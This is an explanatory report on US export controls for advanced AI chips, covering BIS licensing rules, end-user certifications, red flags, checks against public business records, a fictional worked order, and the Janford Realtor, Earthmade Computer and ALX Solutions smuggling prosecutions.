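# Checking what AI chip buyers say against public business records

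## What a chip buyer declares and what can be compared with it

Advanced AI chips are processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Since October 2022, the United States has controlled exports of these chips, and of servers containing them, because of their computing performance. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. Whether a sale is lawful often depends on who will use the chips, where, and for what, and the seller mostly learns this by asking the customer. Because customers can be wrong and some lie, exporters, officials and outside investigators compare their answers with public or purchasable business records: registry filings, websites, customs data, procurement notices, and the property and power records of data centres.

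### Why one sale needs a licence and another does not

BIS wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, improve the design and testing of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track its own citizens. For these reasons, BIS required a licence to send the chips to China and said it would apply a presumption of denial to most applications.

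That first control depended on the chip's destination. Under that rule, a seller needed a licence to ship a chip to Shanghai but not to ship the same chip to Kuala Lumpur, so a Chinese buyer could try to buy through a company in a third country. BIS responded with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023. The update extended licensing to 43 countries, by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). It also added a test based on the buyer's headquarters and ownership. As BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates it, a seller needs a licence for any company, wherever it is located, if the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5. The ultimate parent is the firm at the top of the company's chain of ownership,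 and Country Group D:5 is the BIS list of countries under a United States arms embargo, which includes China.

A broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences worldwide, but BIS never enforced it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) formally rescinded that rule and added a licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries.

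For the three years before that, a data-centre company in Malaysia with Malaysian owners could buy servers without a licence, provided the seller knew of no forbidden use, but a company next door with a parent in Beijing needed a licence for the same servers. The seller had to find out who owned the buyer, because the hardware and delivery address could be nearly identical in both sales.

### One sale, from designer to renter

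A chip designer such as Nvidia often does not sell to the company that will run its chips. In a common arrangement, a contract manufacturer makes the chips, and the designer supplies them to a server maker, which builds them into servers. A distributor buys the servers and resells them to a data-centre operator. The operator installs them and may then rent their computing power to customers who use it remotely, a business called infrastructure as a service.

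BIS distinguishes several parties to an export. The purchaser is the party abroad that agrees to buy. An intermediate consignee, such as a freight forwarder or a bank, takes possession as an agent to pass the goods on. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that receives them, and the end user is the party that "receives and ultimately uses" them. One company can fill several of these roles, but a forwarding agent cannot be the end user. The University of Arkansas at Little Rock (UALR) defines end use for its staff as a detailed description of how the ultimate consignee intends to use the goods.

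The customer makes its main declaration to the seller. This is the end-user certification, a signed statement of the end use, the end user, the location and the parties to the sale. In BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) the agency suggests what to ask for:

- the customer's name, address, website, line of business and role in the sale;
- whether it will use the goods itself, hold them in stock, resell them (and to whom) or rent out their computing power;
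- the end user's name and address, if that is someone else;
- the addresses of delivery and installation;
- where the customer and the end user, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters;
- a promise to obey the export rules and to pass the same duties on to later buyers.

BIS recommends such statements from domestic customers as well as foreign ones. Domestic statements matter because a sale inside the United States is not an export and so requires no export filing. A reseller there can take delivery before the government has any information about the goods.

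The exporter's declaration goes to the government. If the sale needs a licence, the exporter names the parties in its application to BIS. If it does not, the exporter enters the letters NLR, for "no license required", in the electronic filing that accompanies the shipment, which certifies that the sale needs no licence, as BIS's *Definitions of Terms* explains. That certification relies on what the customer told the seller about its owners and plans. BIS lets exporters repeat a customer's statements in official documents unless something suspicious obliges them to verify, so an honest seller can pass a false answer to the government. The regulations forbid false statements to officials made "indirectly through any other person", according to the unofficial copy in Chan Robles' *Commerce and Foreign Trade*. On its face, that wording covers a customer who lies to an exporter.

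Two more declarations concern the data centre and its renters. BIS advises sellers to get a written statement from the data centre that the end user has permission to operate there and that the site can run the servers. Any declaration by a renter goes to the data-centre operator. A renter receives no goods, so it does not fit the definition of an end user, even though it may be the party that American officials have in mind.

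For years the law on renting computing capacity was unclear. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS had once advised that supplying such capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers. In its 2025 guidance, BIS asked for an attestation that rental providers were not giving companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to train AI models. Since November 2026 it has also expected sellers to keep records of foreign data centres' checks on their own customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access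 to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Even licensed sales to China now depend on second-hand assurances. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some license applications for these sales to case-by-case review. Under that policy, the Chinese importer must vet its own customers and remote users, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), and the exporter must confirm that no barred party will get access.

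Diversion means moving chips to a user, place or use other than the one declared or permitted. It can happen at any link in this chain, even if the chips never cross a border. BIS treats a change of end use or end user within one country as a "transfer (in-country)", which can require its own licence.

### Knowledge and red flags

Many of the export rules apply only where the seller has "knowledge" of the end use, the end user or the destination. The seller doesn't have to be certain. In BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen, for example that the servers will end up in China. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or "willful avoidance of facts".

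The last phrase rules out the defence that nobody told the seller. Suppose a sales manager suspects that a customer is buying for someone in China and tells his staff not to raise the subject. He can truthfully say that nobody told him. But he had little reason to give that instruction unless he expected an unwelcome answer, so the instruction is evidence of what he believed. If the law excused him, sellers could protect themselves by not asking questions. BIS calls this self-blinding. Its "Know Your Customer" guidance warns that a policy of avoiding bad news gives no protection and will usually count as an aggravating factor. It adds that what one employee knows can count as the firm's knowledge.

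No one has put a number on how high a "high probability" must be. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) calls judgements about how much checking is enough "inherently subjective". In May 2025 it read BIS's new chip guidance as groundwork for enforcing this part of the definition. Two months later, American authorities announced a $140 million resolution with an exporter of chip-design software over sales to China. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes the case as an escalation and says the BIS part depended on what the exporter had reason to know, including awareness of a high probability.

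A red flag is a fact suggesting that a sale may end in a violation. BIS refers to "any abnormal circumstances in a transaction" that point to an improper use, user or destination. Its general examples, which are not about AI, are a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a buyer declining installation that the price already includes, and a freight forwarder listed as the final destination. A seller who becomes aware of a red flag must inquire and then reconsider all the information. The sale can proceed if there is an innocent explanation. Otherwise, the seller should drop the sale or report the facts to BIS. A seller who ships anyway risks a finding that it had knowledge.

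Under the general guidance, exporters have no duty to "go behind" what a customer tells them unless a red flag has come in or a specific rule requires it. A competent front company, which buys on behalf of a hidden party, will supply tidy paperwork, and the fact that would expose it may be in a registry the seller has never checked. BIS narrowed this gap for advanced AI chips in May 2025, when it published red flags specific to the trade and urged sellers to look into how long new customers have existed, who owns them and what business they are in.

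### The records and what they can answer

Each kind of business record bears on a different part of the certification.

| Record | Part of the declaration it bears on | Question it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Company registry filing | Name, owners, headquarters | Does the company legally exist, since when, and with which officers and shareholders? |
| Website | Line of business | What does the company tell the public it does? |
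| Customs data | Own use, stock or resale | What goods have crossed borders under this company's name? |
| Procurement notice | End user | Who has asked to buy such chips, or reported buying them? |
| Property and power records | Installation address | Could this site hold, power and cool the servers? |

Some of these records are easier to fake than others. A website costs almost nothing to make, and the person who wrote it may also have signed the certification, so agreement between the two is only weak evidence that the certification is true. A mismatch is more informative. For example, a firm that certifies itself as a cloud provider while its website sells office furniture should have to explain the difference.

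A registry filing carries more legal weight, but in many countries the registrar largely records what the company submits, and some registries do not publish shareholders. A named shareholder may also be holding the shares for the beneficial owner, the person who actually owns or controls the company, whose name then does not appear. The date of incorporation is harder to dispute. BIS suggests that sellers check whether a new customer was formed after October 2022, when the controls began. Many honest data-centre companies were also formed after that date, because demand for AI computing rose sharply at the same time, so a recent date justifies little more than further questions.

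Customs data comes from the declarations of shippers and importers. Commercial providers sell it for some countries, but other countries release nothing useful. The data can show servers leaving a country soon after they arrived, but not diversion to another party within that country.

Procurement notices come from prospective end users. A Chinese university's tender for a particular restricted chip is evidence that someone there expects to be able to get it. The notice may not show how the chip would reach the university, and it does not prove that any were delivered.

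Property and power records can help show whether a site could run the chips a buyer declares, since servers need floor space, electricity and cooling. A small office cannot run a large cluster, even if the buyer signs a form saying it will. Operators and utilities often keep these figures private, though that may change in some places. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

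### How this differs from screening a name

Exporters already run a simpler check on nearly every order. They search for the customer's name in the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several US government lists of restricted parties. One of these is the Entity List, where BIS names parties that may receive controlled goods only under a licence, which BIS often refuses. The seller learns from this search whether the government has already listed the customer, but not whether the customer has described itself truthfully. A front company registered last month will pass because the government has not yet identified it.

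For AI chips, list screening misses more than new names. The licensing test in force since November 2023 covers every company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, and the great majority of those companies are on no list. A seller can screen such a buyer, find no match, and still need a licence, so it also has to trace the buyer's owners.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* reports that BIS encourages exporters both to screen against the Consolidated Screening List and to research new or unfamiliar customers thoroughly. BIS's advice to banks on trade with Russia falls somewhere between these two checks. It recommends that banks go beyond the official lists and check customers, and where appropriate the customers' own customers, against lists of companies that have shipped sensitive goods to Russia since 2023. Those lists come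 from public trade data, so a company can appear on one before any government has acted against it. BIS tells banks to look closely at a listed company for red flags, but does not treat the listing as proof of wrongdoing.

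## The 2025 United States guidance on what sellers should check

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply. Controls went back to their state of December 2024, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. Exporters could again sell to many countries without a licence, but sales to China and to other countries in BIS's groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 stayed under strict control. D:1 and D:4 cover countries that raise national security or missile-technology concerns. For a sale to Malaysia or India, officials would usually have no licence application to read, so examining the buyer was left to the seller.

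BIS published three papers the same day. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes them as interpretive guidance on Chinese-designed chips such as Huawei's Ascend, a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, and compliance guidance on preventing diversion. The five-page compliance guidance lists eleven red flags, seven due diligence actions and the contents of a suggested customer statement. Sellers are meant to take these actions with new customers and with companies that rent out computing power, especially those outside Country Group A:1, which Mayer Brown's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as the traditional US partners in export control.

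### The red flags, sorted by record

BIS lists the flags without saying where a seller should look for the answers. Most of them correspond to a particular kind of record.

| What the seller looks up | Red flag | Due diligence action |
|---|---|---|
| Date of incorporation | None | Check when the customer was formed, for example whether after October 2022 |
| Purchase history | The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, or received some and then significantly more | None |
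| Address | The customer gives only a home address for more chips than one person could use; the delivery or installation address is unknown; the address matches or resembles that of a restricted party; the end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company; the purchaser is in a country that requires a licence | None |
| Web presence | The company has little or nothing online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language | None |
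| Line of business | The named recipient, such as a freight forwarder or mail centre, has no evident need for many servers | Check whether the customer's business fits the order |
| Parent company | The seller cannot establish where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, or the customer will not say | Trace the owners, looking for a headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau |
| Data-centre capacity | The data centre does not or cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling and space | Get a written attestation, and look harder at sites of 10 megawatts or more |
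| The customer's own renters | The rental provider does not or cannot affirm that its users have no headquarters in China | None |

The two remaining actions are to warn customers in advance that the chips are under United States control, and to obtain an end-user certification.

More of the flags concern addresses than anything else, and a seller can check an address easily. It can look at a map and street photographs, and search the Consolidated Screening List by address as well as by name. The address search can catch a new, unlisted company that shares a floor with a listed one. It will also produce false alarms, since a large office tower can hold hundreds of unrelated companies. The flag for purchasers in countries to which exports require a licence differs from the others, because an honest buyer there raises it simply by giving its address. The seller responds to that flag by applying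 for a licence.

Purchase history is much harder to look up. A seller's own accounts show only what it sold. In customs data, a shipment that went through a distributor may appear under the distributor's name, and purchases inside the buyer's country do not appear. A seller will often have to ask a new customer what it has bought before.

Checking the website flag requires someone who can read the other language. A company might describe itself to American suppliers as a regional cloud provider and advertise to Chinese customers on a page that the suppliers never open. BIS does not specify which differences between the language versions matter, and many, such as an outdated translation, are harmless.

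A company that is willing to lie can avoid the flags about data-centre capacity and renters by signing, because both arise when a company "does not or cannot affirm" something. For capacity, BIS partly addresses this by recommending as best practice that suppliers visit the site or use certified independent auditors to confirm what the data centre has attested. It recommends no comparable outside check on who rents the computing power.

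### What the customer statement can establish

The suggested statement covers the parties, their addresses and headquarters, and the intended use of the goods. BIS also advises sellers to ask new customers for a copy of their business licence, list the items with their export classification numbers, and have a named person sign and date the form and give a telephone number and email address. As a separate due diligence step, it suggests that customers certify they will not pass the chips on for military-intelligence uses or weapons of mass destruction.

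From outside the company, a seller can usually check its legal name, registered address and date of formation, and get some idea of what it does. The seller can also check whether a delivery address exists, and a visitor can see what is there. BIS gives two examples of errors to look for: a line of business that does not match the goods, and a telephone number from a different country than the customer's stated location.

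The seller needs a third party to check other answers. The company running the data centre can confirm that the end user has permission to operate there, though that company may want the sale to go through. The seller may also need outside help to find the ultimate parent, since registry filings do not always reveal it.

The rest depends on the customer's word. Business records describe the past and present, so they cannot show whether a buyer will resell servers next year, whom it will accept as a renter, or whether it will keep a promise to obey the export rules. Still, a customer that has signed a clear promise cannot easily claim later that it misunderstood the terms, and BIS notes that unwillingness to attest to something may itself be a red flag. But a signature is weak evidence of sincerity, because a front company loses little by signing.

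### Why almost every new AI company raises a flag

Together, the two flags about purchase history cover a very large share of the market. One applies to companies that received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, and the other to companies that received some before then and significantly more afterwards. A customer avoids both only if it was already buying before the controls began and has not greatly increased its orders since. Few growing AI companies fit that description, and no company founded after October 2022 can. Companies founded after that date also fit BIS's example of an incorporation date that deserves attention.

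The reason for choosing October 2022 is that nobody needed a front company to buy these chips for China until the controls existed, so fronts set up for the purpose will be young and have no earlier purchases. But honest start-ups look the same, so the lack of earlier purchases does little to separate the two groups. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 percent of new customers are fronts, and that all fronts and 95 percent of honest new customers have no purchases from before October 2022. Finding that a customer has none then raises the chance that it is a front from 2 percent to about 2.1 percent. Now suppose that 20 percent of fronts share an address with a restricted party, but only 1 percent of honest customers do. Finding a shared address raises the chance from 2 percent to about 29 percent.

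The purchase-history flags have a larger legal effect than their value as evidence would suggest. If nearly every new AI company raises a flag by being new, a chip seller can seldom rely on the general rule that it may trust a customer's answers when there are no flags, and will have to make inquiries about almost every new buyer. The customer cannot change its age or purchase history, so the seller has to look for an explanation supported by evidence, such as investors, staff, signed contracts or a lease on data-centre space. BIS does not say how much evidence is enough.

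### What binds the seller and when it must stop

WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) calls the May papers "nonregulatory guidance", and A&O Shearman, another law firm, describes them as "not official rules". BIS likewise presents the contents of its customer statement as "suggestions" that are not meant to replace procedures that already work for a company.

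The older guidance has a similar status, although BIS prints it inside the regulations as *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*. A sentence near the beginning reads: "This guidance does not change or interpret the EAR", meaning the Export Administration Regulations. BIS (2004) proposed a rule that would delete that sentence and create a safe harbour connected to the red flags, meaning protection for exporters that followed set steps. The sentence was still there in January 2026, and BIS offers no safe harbour in the 2025 guidance either. A seller that makes every recommended check has good evidence of its care but could still face a penalty.

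The binding rules are the licence requirements, the ban on false statements, and the ban on going ahead with a sale while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The advice still matters legally because it affects what a seller can claim not to have known. Mayer Brown warns that ignoring a red flag may be evidence that the seller had "reason to know" of a violation. Skipping a recommended site visit breaks no rule in itself, but if the servers later turn up in China, officials can ask why the seller skipped it.

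Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) goes further than the older guidance, concluding that BIS expects companies to carry out the seven actions whether or not a red flag is present. The two are compatible if the actions are expected but not required. Omitting them would then not be a violation, but Crowell & Moring and A&O Shearman both warn that it can make the penalty heavier if a violation occurs.

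Put together, the two sets of BIS guidance give a seller roughly this procedure:

1. Tell the customer, before doing business, that the chips fall under United States rules and would need a licence for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from a few exempted ones.
2. Collect the signed certification, the business licence of a new customer, and the data centre's attestation.
3. Compare each answer with a record that the customer did not supply, where one exists, and note errors, gaps and mismatches.
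4. Ask the customer to explain each red flag and to provide evidence.
5. Give the whole file to a responsible senior official, including anything the sales staff have heard.
6. Ship if the evidence explains the flags and the sale needs no licence. Otherwise, drop the sale or send the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application, and wait for an answer.

The senior official needs the sales staff's information because a firm may be liable based on what a salesperson heard informally, even if its compliance department saw no problems in the paperwork.

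The seller must stop if it lacks a licence the sale requires, or if it knows that a violation has happened or will happen. BIS also advises stopping if a red flag is unresolved, since officials may later treat the flag as proof that the seller knew of a violation.

Renting computing power made this judgement especially difficult in 2025. BIS had advised in 2009 that such services fell outside its rules, and it reaffirmed that advice in 2014, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. A Chinese company renting time in a Malaysian data centre was therefore a red flag but not clearly a violation. BIS said that a licence might be necessary if the seller knew both that the provider would train AI models for companies from D:5 countries or Macau and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.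 A seller of servers would rarely have direct evidence of how the models would be used.

BIS also warned foreign companies that it could put them on the Entity List for training such models, even if they had broken no export rule. Crowell & Moring compares this to a secondary sanction, a penalty a government imposes on foreigners for dealings outside its jurisdiction. Data-centre operators therefore had a reason to vet their renters whether or not renting counted as an export.

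### An invented order from Southeast Asia

Suppose that in March 2026 a fictional cloud company in Malaysia orders 300 servers from an American server maker. The sale needs no licence at that time if the buyer has described its owners and plans truthfully.

| Declaration | Record consulted | Result | Follow-up question | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formed in February 2024 | Company registry, business licence | The date is correct, and falls after October 2022 | Who founded and financed the company? | The founders saw rising demand for AI computing |
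| First purchase of advanced AI chips | Seller's accounts, commercial customs data | No earlier imports appear | Why is the first order so large, and who is paying? | The company has just raised money and signed its first big customer |
| Office in Kuala Lumpur | Registry, street photographs, screening list searched by address | It is a virtual office with dozens of other tenants, none of them listed | Where do the staff work? | Small companies often register at a service provider's address |
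| Cloud provider serving Southeast Asia | English and Chinese versions of the website | Only the Chinese version advertises to customers in mainland China | What do those customers rent, and on which machines? | The page sells ordinary web hosting on older equipment |
| Line of business: cloud computing | Business description in the registry, job advertisements | The registry entry reads "IT consulting and trading" | When did the company start running servers, and who operates them? | The founders chose a broad description and never updated it |
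| No parent company; Malaysian owners | Shareholder filing | A Singapore holding company owns 40 percent | Who owns the holding company, and where are they based? | Investors often hold shares through such companies |
| Servers to be installed at a data centre in Johor | Data centre's attestation, site visit | The lease is genuine, but the hall will not open until August | Where will the servers be between delivery and August? | The company ordered early because it expected a long wait |
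| No renter will train models for companies from D:5 countries or Macau | None public; the company's contracts and its checks on renters | The company signs the attestation but withholds its renters' names | Will it let an independent auditor see the contracts? | Its contracts contain confidentiality clauses |

Simply counting the flags would mislead the seller. A lack of earlier purchases and a virtual office are to be expected of a young company, so they add little once the seller knows the company was formed recently. The company's age does not explain the holding company, the Chinese-language page or the months between delivery and installation. The seller should focus mainly on those three, which need separate explanations.

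The seller could still end up shipping or refusing the order. Suppose the buyer sends an ownership chart, and the Singapore registry confirms that the holding company belongs to a Malaysian family. The data centre confirms in writing that it will store the servers in a locked room until August. An auditor reads the rental contracts and finds that the renters are a Malaysian bank and two universities. The hosting advertised on the web page turns out to run on old machines. The seller can then record these findings and ship, although it still has only the buyer's word about future renters.

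Suppose the buyer replies that its shareholder values privacy, and asks for delivery to a logistics warehouse instead of the data centre. The seller still cannot tell where one of the owners is based, and it no longer knows where the servers will be installed. Both are red flags on BIS's list, though they do not prove diversion. The seller should not ship on a promise that the details will follow. It can drop the order or give BIS the facts.

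The same order would fall under different rules a few months later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sales of these servers to Malaysia have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 unless the recipient qualifies as headquartered in the United States. The seller would still need to make the comparisons, but before applying to BIS.

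### How lawyers received the guidance, and what has changed since

Exporters already knew many of the flags. Miller & Chevalier notes that BIS had issued similar guidance about the diversion of less advanced chips to Russia and Iran, and that manufacturers and distributors would recognise the warnings about missing websites, virtual offices and addresses shared with listed parties. The flags written for AI chips were about purchases since 2022 and customers without the business or infrastructure to train models.

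Law firms mostly told their clients to expect enforcement. WilmerHale reported that a BIS official had told an industry panel that the agency planned larger penalties where red flags had been present or due diligence inadequate, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way, Law Firms Say*. In the same article, Gibson Dunn says that the existing controls and the new red flags prepared the ground for aggressive enforcement, even though the end of the AI Diffusion Rule might look like relief for chip companies. Akin suggested that the government might also be using the guidance as leverage in negotiations with countries that wanted American chips. These firms sell compliance advice and have some interest in stressing the risk, but the official's reported remark supports their reading.

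Law firms also expected the guidance to create work for companies other than exporters. Hughes Hubbard told data-centre operators to prepare for more questions from chip suppliers, and Steptoe gave similar advice to companies that receive the chips. Mayer Brown thought that sellers would need fewer licences but do much more checking, and that the process might prove "onerous and uncertain". It said BIS's Validated End User programme, which approves trusted data-centre operators in advance, might be a clearer route. A seller can then rely on a government decision instead of judging the red flags itself and having to defend that judgement later.

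BIS does not appear to have revised the May 2025 guidance. By January 2026, it had not added the eleven flags to the regulations, when the "Know Your Customer" supplement listed 29 others. On 31 May 2026, BIS published separate guidance on sales to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. This guidance restated the licence requirement of November 2023. After it was published, the law firm Baker McKenzie still directed data-centre operators to the May 2025 policy statement on training AI models.

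The November 2026 rule made part of the advice much stricter. Under the 2025 guidance, a rental provider's refusal to identify its users was a red flag. National Law Review reports that under the new rule, BIS presumes the seller has knowledge if a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information to verify compliance, unless the seller resolves the matter before going ahead. BIS also measures size differently. The 10 megawatt figure in the 2025 guidance referred to the capacity of the whole data centre, whoever used it, while the new threshold counts the computing power available to companies from D:5 countries and Macau.

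## Janford Realtor, ALX Solutions and Earthmade Computer: line of business and address

A seller can check a customer's business and address against outside records fairly cheaply, and BIS included both checks in its 2025 guidance. Three American prosecutions show that the usefulness of these checks depends heavily on whose business and address the seller examines. Prosecutors say that the people behind Janford Realtor in Florida, and behind ALX Solutions and Earthmade Computer in California, obtained AI chips or servers inside the United States and sent them to China without licences. Janford's name was that of a property company, ALX named a customer in Singapore that officials could not find, and Earthmade did sell computers. The charges in all three cases are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent. In a fourth case, the Houston company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty.

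### Janford Realtor: a property company in name

Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned and controlled Janford Realtor LLC, a Tampa company. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), they worked with Jing Chen and Brian Raymond, a supplier in Alabama, and used Janford as a front to buy Nvidia chips for China. Prosecutors say the conspiracy ran from September 2023 to November 2025, when agents arrested all four men, and that the chips travelled through Malaysia and Thailand.

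The indictment covers four exports. Two, between October 2024 and January 2025, allegedly delivered 400 A100 chips to China. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100 chips and, separately, 50 H200 chips. All three chip models are Nvidia data-centre processors that needed a licence for export to China at the time. Prosecutors say that nobody applied for a licence and that more than $3.89 million came from China by wire transfer. They also say the men lied about where the chips were going, but the department's announcement gives no detail about whom they allegedly lied to.

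The announcement adds that Janford, despite its name, never took part in a real estate transaction. A chip supplier would have seen a property company's name on an order for AI chips and could have asked about it without consulting any record. This mismatch resembles BIS's example of the small bakery ordering lasers. It is harder to establish from public records that the company had no property business, because deeds name buyers and sellers but usually not their agents. Even a working estate agency can therefore leave few public traces. Investigators are much better placed to find that a company closed no deals, since they can obtain its bank records.

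The missing deals weaken the most natural innocent explanation, that a genuine property firm bought servers to fit out a data centre for a client or to start a new line of business. If prosecutors are right, Janford had no existing business to expand. But people do take over dormant companies and keep the old names, and a supplier that heard this explanation would have needed other evidence, such as a lease or a customer contract, to decide whether to believe it.

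Prosecutors say Raymond sold chips to Ho and others through his electronics company, knowing that they were bound for China. OODA Loop identifies the company as Bitworks, a distributor of AI hardware in Huntsville that acquired the equipment legally and then sold it to Janford. Raymond was the person best placed to notice that a property company was buying chips, and he is accused of helping it. The manufacturers and distributors that supplied Bitworks would have seen an order from an AI hardware business, which would have passed the line-of-business check. They would have learned of Janford only if they had asked Bitworks who its customers were and Bitworks had answered truthfully.

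BIS's suggested customer statement asks resellers for that information, but a reseller that is part of a scheme can name someone else. Fortune (2025) reports that, according to the indictment, the group also placed orders through a second American company, which prosecutors did not name. A manufacturer could therefore have had two customers that seemed unrelated but were buying for the same people.

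Homeland Security Investigations, BIS and the Defense Department's criminal investigators worked on the case. They evidently knew enough to stop the later shipments, but by then the 400 A100 chips had already shipped. Ho's lawyer declined to comment, ArcaMax reported, and Raymond did not respond to Fortune. Corvex, which Raymond had advised as a consultant, told Fortune that it had no part in the alleged activities and had withdrawn a job offer to him.

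### Earthmade Computer: a business that matched the order

Earthmade Computer, in the City of Industry near Los Angeles, would have looked much better to a supplier. A grand jury indicted its owner, Greg Lui, on 29 September 2026, and agents arrested him on 1 October. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of smuggling servers worth over that amount to China, and quotes an FBI official as saying the Chinese government was the buyer. Prosecutors say the purchases took place in 2023 and 2024.

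Lui and others allegedly gave the manufacturers declarations listing users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Sales to those two countries needed no licence at the time. Prosecutors say freight forwarders then moved the servers on to China.

Several of the checks in the 2025 guidance would have turned up little about Earthmade itself. After the arrest, Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, found a wide range of servers based on Supermicro equipment, one Dell server and several Nvidia products on the company's website. An order for servers fits that business. Lui founded the company in 2021, according to *涉走私逾3億元AI產品去中國 華男不認罪 家屬痛哭* in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. Because that was before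 the controls of October 2022, BIS's suggested check for firms formed after that month would not have flagged it.

World Journal also reports that Lui had earlier run a hot pot restaurant, which opened in 2012 and closed in 2021. A supplier that researched him might have wondered how a former restaurateur was financing such large orders. That question would have concerned his money and customers rather than his line of business, because many people change trades and his current business was clear.

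A reseller can plausibly order almost any number of servers. When a hospital orders a thousand, the seller can compare the number with what a hospital needs. A reseller's needs depend on its customers, so even after confirming that a buyer is a reseller, the seller still has to check those customers. In Earthmade's case, it would have been useful to check whether the declared users in Malaysia and Singapore existed, what they did and where they would run the machines. Press accounts of the indictment do not name those users, so it is hard to judge whether a registry search would have exposed them.

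One order shows that accurate shipping papers may not reveal where servers end up. In January 2024, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers with H100 chips from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million, or roughly $282,000 each. A packing list recorded their shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Two months after the order, World Journal reports, an alleged co-conspirator wrote to a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to a buyer in China. On this account, the packing list was accurate because the servers did go to Malaysia, as the manufacturer had heard they would. A seller that asked for proof of delivery could have received a genuine document.

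The email did not help the manufacturer, because it went to a foreign government after the sale. But it means that someone in Malaysia's government had received a written statement about the diversion roughly two and a half years before the indictment. It is unclear whether that official passed it to Washington.

Prosecutors also rely on bank records. Kovar reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies are usually paid to move goods and have little reason to pay for hundreds of servers. One of them could have been passing on a client's payment, but then the client would need to be identified. The manufacturer would have seen the payments it received from Earthmade, but not the transfers from the shipping companies.

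Lui pleaded not guilty on 5 October 2026. World Journal reports that the judge allowed his release on security of about $1.5 million, the value of his three properties. At that hearing, his lawyer said Lui had learned in 2025 that a business partner in New York was under investigation, had expected to be drawn in, and had not fled. This suggests that investigators may have reached Earthmade through another case rather than through anything odd in its own paperwork. Nvidia told Bloomberg that its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions, but did not say whether this was one of them, according to a report also carried by NDTV Profit as *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

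### ALX Solutions: a customer that was not at its address

ALX Solutions, in El Monte, California, falls between the other two companies. Its business did not obviously clash with its orders, but the customer it declared did not check out. Agents arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, in August 2025. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* accuses them of using ALX to export AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China without a licence between October 2022 and July 2025.

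ALX bought from the server maker Super Micro. According to Manufacturing Digital's *Two Charged With Exporting NVIDIA AI Chips to China*, a 2023 invoice for more than $28.4 million carried a declaration that the chips were for a client in Singapore. A US export control officer in Singapore later found no such company at the given address.

A company that does not exist at its stated address is a more serious concern than one with a puzzling name, because it cannot be running servers there, whereas a property company in principle could. The explanation could still be innocent, since the customer may have moved, a clerk may have copied the address wrongly, or the address may belong to an agent who receives the company's post. Any real customer can clear this up quickly by sending its registration number and current lease.

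Super Micro could have checked this before the sale. Singapore's company registry is public and sells extracts listing a company's registered address and officers. A search might have shown that no company of that name existed, or that it was registered elsewhere. For a $28.4 million server sale, Super Micro could also have paid someone in Singapore to visit the address. Neither step would have worked as well against a buyer who had registered a real company and rented an office for it, which anyone can do.

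Investigators compared ALX's export records with business records and the websites of the companies that received its shipments. They found that at least 21 shipments, the last of them in December 2024, had gone to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Super Micro could easily have checked those companies' websites if it had known their names. But ALX exported the goods itself after buying them, so the names were in ALX's government filings and not in Super Micro's files.

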